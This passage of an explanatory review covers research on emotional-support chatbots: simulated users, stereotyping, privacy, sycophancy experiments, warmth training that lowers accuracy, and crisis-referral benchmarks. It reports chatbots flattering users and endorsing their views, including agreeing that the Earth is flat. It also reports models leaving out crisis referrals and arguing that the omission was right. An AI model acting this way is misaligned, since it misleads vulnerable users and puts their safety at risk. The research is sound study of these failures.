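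The best evidence on that question comes from online shopping. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask an AI agent to do things such as return an order, and compared the results with those for simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

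On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of the US participants. On another set of tasks, it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers but only 39% of people. The researchers had chosen the first set because the agent failed in all five trial runs, so some of the first gap would probably appear with new simulated customers too. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its success rates were off by an average of 12 percentage points for US speakers of standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was as inaccurate for Indians as for African American Vernacular English speakers.

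Simulated users may still be good enough to rank chatbots. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how humanlike simulated users seem, cites a study of maths tutoring and document writing in which simulators with user profiles ranked chatbots much as people did. *MirrorBench* also lists common faults in simulated users, including wordiness, drifting out of role and losing track of the user's goal.

These faults could be worse in emotional support, because only the user can say whether a reply helped, whereas anyone can check whether a refund arrived. A polite simulated user who explains their feelings in full sentences is also easier to support than someone who types "whatever" and closes the window. A team can use simulated users to find obvious failures, such as a chatbot that keeps giving advice after being asked to stop. It still needs to test the chatbot with real users, including those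 who write least like the simulated ones, before claiming that it adapts well to people.

### Stereotypes, wrong inferences and privacy

When a model knows someone's culture, it may write about the culture instead of the problem. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, Llama was especially likely to use the words "filial" and "piety" in replies to Confucian personas, and "grog" in replies to English-speaking ones. It addressed some women as "señora". The researchers also measured whether replies to each group stayed close to the topic or clustered around the group's characteristics. Confucian culture was the only attribute for which all four models' replies leaned towards the group's characteristics. A user in Seoul who has missed a promotion may not want to read about duty to parents.

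Using a person's history avoids group stereotypes but can produce mistakes about the individual. One user in Zheng and colleagues' paper is angry that someone dismissed their restaurant experience. Because the user often mentioned past achievements, the researchers infer "strong self-esteem". Someone who keeps listing achievements could just as well be insecure. If a chatbot stores a mistaken inference as fact, it will affect later replies, and the user may never find out why those replies seem slightly off.

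Han and colleagues report more serious errors. MindTailor sometimes merged separate statements into a quotation the user never wrote, shifted dates by a year, or rated the risk as low when a post contained explicit crisis language. In one example, an exhausted worker mentions taking less medication than prescribed. The worker's earlier posts show a fear of medication that comes from seeing other people struggle with substances. MindTailor's reply, as the researchers paraphrase it, praises the worker's cautious approach and suggests snacks, cooling breaks and talking to others. The replies from MentalAgora and ES-VR, which had no information about the fear, both advised consulting a doctor. MindTailor had modelled the user better, but it fitted its reply so closely to the fear that it left out the most important advice.

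Adaptation also gives a chatbot more private information to leak or misuse. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, privacy had the strongest link to trust. Yet most of the people Volpato and colleagues interviewed had fewer privacy concerns with a chatbot than with other people, and many told it a great deal about their lives. A reply can also expose someone without a security breach. For example, if it mentions a brother's addiction that the user brought up in an earlier conversation, anyone looking at the screen can read it.

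Using old posts also raises a problem of consent. People on Reddit write under pseudonyms, and few would expect a system to assemble a year of their posts into a psychological profile. Han and colleagues note that search engines can still find the original posts, so they rephrased the examples they published and released the data only to people who accept a usage agreement. A company using this method should ask permission first, show users the resulting profile and let them correct or delete it. For many replies, it wouldn't need a profile, because a chatbot can ask what someone wants and discard the answer when the conversation ends.

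## Checking that a welcome reply also helps

A chatbot can give someone the reply they wanted without helping them. Suppose the person who missed the promotion writes, "My manager has wanted me out for years, and this proves it. I'm handing in my notice tomorrow." The message contains a feeling, an interpretation and a plan, and a reply can support any of them.

| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
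| Validates the feeling | "You trained two of the people who got it. Of course you're hurt and angry tonight." |
| Endorses the interpretation | "Your manager has clearly been trying to push you out." |
| Endorses the plan | "Good. Hand in your notice and let them find out what they've lost." |

The chatbot has enough information to validate the feeling, which makes sense whatever the manager intended, but not enough to judge the manager's motives or whether this person can afford to be out of work. All three replies sound warm, though, and someone this angry may feel best understood by a chatbot that agrees with everything.

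Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of replies, so people's liking for agreement can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. A high score for perceived empathy won't reveal this problem, because the agreement may have raised the score. The reception score that PereGRM uses in training has the same weakness.

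### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured endorsement separately from comfort. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, half from venting communities and half from advice communities, and left out posts that used words such as "vent" or "advice". GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once without a persona, once as the writer's close friend, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

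Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviours. For each behaviour, a judge first decided whether it was present and then rated its strength from 1 to 4. A factor analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups:

| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating emotions, calming the person, affirming their worth | 80–93% |
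| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, questioning a moral judgement | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing about causes and motives, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% |

Endorsing barely correlated with soothing (.04) or reframing (−.10), so a team can't use how comforting a chatbot is to estimate how much it endorses.

The personas changed the mix. Compared with replies written without a persona, the average scores moved by these amounts, in standard deviations:

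| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to endorse the user's explanation of events, and 7 points more likely to endorse their view of who was to blame. But they were no more likely to intensify the user's emotion.

The model's replies to venting posts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for soothing and 0.31 higher for endorsing than its replies to requests for advice. The difference in endorsing was still 0.23 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for the posts' length, topic and negative emotion, and for whether they described a conflict. In a larger set of posts, people who used both venting and advice communities wrote in more all-or-nothing terms when venting. The model therefore tended to agree more in the setting where people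 state their views more absolutely.

To check the judges, two annotators with clinical training scored 60 of the replies without knowing the persona. Lay raters, 94 US adults, used a simplified version of the same scheme. Their agreement, as weighted kappa, was:

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
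| Experts' average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The judges did well, but for endorsement, the expert ratings they were compared with are an uncertain standard. With only 60 replies, the experts' true agreement with one another could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The scoring guide may have caused some of their disagreement. Raters are supposed to choose a level only after deciding that the behaviour is present, yet the lowest level for agreement about motives is "No endorsement".

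Both experts marked 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them. The majority also correctly found no endorsement in 86% of the cases without it. At those rates, if 30 of 100 replies endorsed something, lay raters would miss 12 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the rest.

Chi and colleagues suggest that lay raters miss endorsement because it comes in warm, measured language that resembles validation. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A rater who agrees with the user that the sister is selfish may also see nothing to flag. Lay raters also weren't clearly worse at spotting endorsement than reframing, which they caught 67% of the time. The low agreement between individual lay raters is better evidence that they find endorsement particularly difficult to judge. Their intraclass correlation was 0.08 for endorsing and just under 0.3 for the other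 two groups.

Lay raters found the personas about equally helpful (2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no persona). A team that relied on these ratings wouldn't have known that one persona endorsed more than another, but training on them would have rewarded endorsement very little, since the friend scored only slightly higher. However, these raters were reading replies to strangers, and people seem to respond differently when a chatbot agrees with them about their own lives.

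### Sycophancy and other relationships

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments. In the last, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 55% most wanted to continue with the affirming version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Training a model on such choices would reward agreement.

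The first two experiments compared the support people want with the support a sycophantic chatbot provides. In one, 228 people rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the other, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and rated the support they had received.

| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from AI (Cohen's d) | Sycophantic AI's lead over neutral AI (Cohen's d) |
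|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information: advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The sycophantic chatbot was thus better than the neutral one at giving people what they mainly want from friends and family, but no better at informing them. In a third experiment, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

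The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people, and were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it. The researchers suggest that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot offers the same understanding without effort.

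The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. It also compares two chatbots, so it can't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a model remove validating and affirming language from its replies. It therefore validated feelings less and also agreed less, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A chatbot that says "of course you're hurt" but takes no position on the manager's motives might have the same effect on friendships, or none.

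The evidence on conflicts is mixed too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people, a sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

Participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, but over the three weeks its effect on their emotional well-being was no different from that of the others. The researchers also cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. This resembles Nils and Rimé's finding that empathic human listeners brought people relief but did not help them recover. Three weeks is short, and nobody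 knows whether these effects grow or fade over a year of use.

### Whether warmth lowers accuracy

A warm style may also make a model more likely to get facts wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), three of the same researchers, tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the models about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

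Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, and the warm one sympathised and agreed.

Training on any new material can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage.

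Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment needed a version trained on the original, unaltered replies. They ran one with 15,870 conversations and three small models. Averaging their results over the models gives:

| Test | Correct before training | After training on unaltered replies | After training on warm replies |
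|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

In this experiment, warm replies did no more harm than ordinary ones. Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and small models seem to lose general ability more easily during training. That loss could have masked a harmful effect of warmth that shows up in larger, more lightly trained models.

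Other results in the same paper support the original worry. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm all the time, with no training, lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Of the eight instructions tested, the one to be warm about emotions and direct about facts gave the best trivia score. Results for a small Llama model were erratic, with a large gain in maths and a large loss in medical reasoning. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) likewise found that instructions had a weaker and less consistent effect than training.

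Shi and colleagues also trained models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests. When every example was warm, all three models did worse on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure (from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%). When the tone varied to suit the task, all three scored higher than this (42%, 51% and 62%). The varied set included firm replies to users who wanted agreement, so tone alone may not explain the difference. Still, a chatbot can respond gently to a patient's fear and then state the correct dose plainly, and developers can train it on examples that do both.

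### When comfort is enough

Someone whose dog died this morning may have no mistaken belief to correct, but comfort still makes the evening easier. It would be odd to call that comfort worthless because it had no effect three weeks later, since nobody judges a friend's visit that way. Inzlicht and colleagues make a similar case for empathic AI.

Agreement can also be right, and Chi and colleagues point out that it can affirm a user who has been treated unfairly. If a boss presents an employee's analysis as his own for the third time, a chatbot that looked for his side of the story would be dismissing a fair complaint. Agreement becomes risky when the chatbot treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. It has only the user's account, but it can say, "If he put his name on your work, that was wrong."

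Worries about friendship also assume that the user has friends. For someone without them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all. In the three-week experiment, the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the main results, so it gives no reason to think that isolated users are especially prone to prefer AI. But friends and family also question people's judgement, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and an isolated user has less of that protection. Isolation is therefore a good reason for a chatbot to offer comfort, but not to endorse a decision such as resigning in the middle of the night.

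### Recognising a crisis and referring the person to help

Someone at risk of suicide needs more than comfort. They may need a crisis line, an emergency service or someone to stay with them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and a separate checklist for each conversation, usually by revising a model's draft. Three LLM judges then applied the checklists.

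The median model met 85% of the criteria for compassion and 98% of those for not moralising, but only 70% for directing people to help and 46% for de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians had specified for getting help. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

A chatbot can miss a step and still offer help, although TIME covered the research under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which the chatbot missed a step. They found that it offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, about 2% of recognised crises ended without any such route. More often, the chatbot gave incomplete or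 generic guidance. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, it had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of its final reply, the only one the judges scored.

Models don't seem to miss criteria mainly because they lack ability. The researchers showed each model a reply that met a criterion it had missed. For most of the lost marks, the model could apply the criterion once told about it, but still didn't judge the other reply to be better. In 39% of their explanations about missing referrals, models argued that leaving the referral out was right. The test can't show whether that is ever correct, because it is a clinical question.

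The scores have other limits. Longer replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moves the top model to seventh place. The checklists assume US services, and the scores are only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

Most of these conversations were also short, and risk often emerges slowly. The company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. The testers succeeded in 18, and the most common fault was sycophancy.

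A referral also has to be easy to use. OpenAI has added a feature that lets users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact if they are in distress. But Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, used to set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and retired much of the detailed advice on style. Three of the values bear directly on emotional support. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

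| Value | What it asks of a model | What it might mean for the person about to resign |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Attend to people's circumstances, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work | Notice that they are deciding while angry, and ask whether they have another job |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of | Admit that it can't tell what the manager intended |
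| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Help them weigh the decision and leave it to them |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and the values can conflict. If the person says their mind is made up and asks for a resignation letter, respect for agency favours writing it, while care might favour suggesting they wait until morning to send it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

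Ibrahim and colleagues report that Anthropic also wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. Anthropic's own research on conversations with Claude, cited in the sycophancy experiments, found that sycophancy occurred most often in relationship advice and that users sometimes pushed for validation. Only tests can show how far a model follows its developer's published values.

### Four checks, in order

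Before any distressed user uses a new version of a chatbot, the team should test its crisis replies in simulated conversations and have clinicians review the replies. The team can then run four checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

1. Ask users for an immediate rating. They should say separately whether they felt understood and whether they got the kind of help they wanted. This will catch cold or badly judged replies, but it won't reliably catch endorsement.

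2. Have experts rate a sample. They should look for guesses about other people's motives stated as fact, support for risky plans, and missing referrals. The team can also ask factual questions twice, once plainly and once with a sad remark or a false belief added, and compare the answers. An LLM judge can extend the check to more conversations once it agrees with the experts. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a thorough version, in which experts review the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts.

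3. Measure outcomes weeks later. The team should randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version, then ask about their well-being, their relationships, and whether they acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 15.7 / d² people. An effect as small as the one on social satisfaction (d = 0.20) requires about 390 people per group, or 465 if one in six drops out.

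4. Compare results across groups of users. An average can hide harm to teenagers, to people with few confidants or to those who mostly vent. But testing whether an effect differs between two equally large groups by 0.20 takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size. Most teams won't have them, so they should choose a few comparisons in advance, report how uncertain the results are, and read some conversations from each group.
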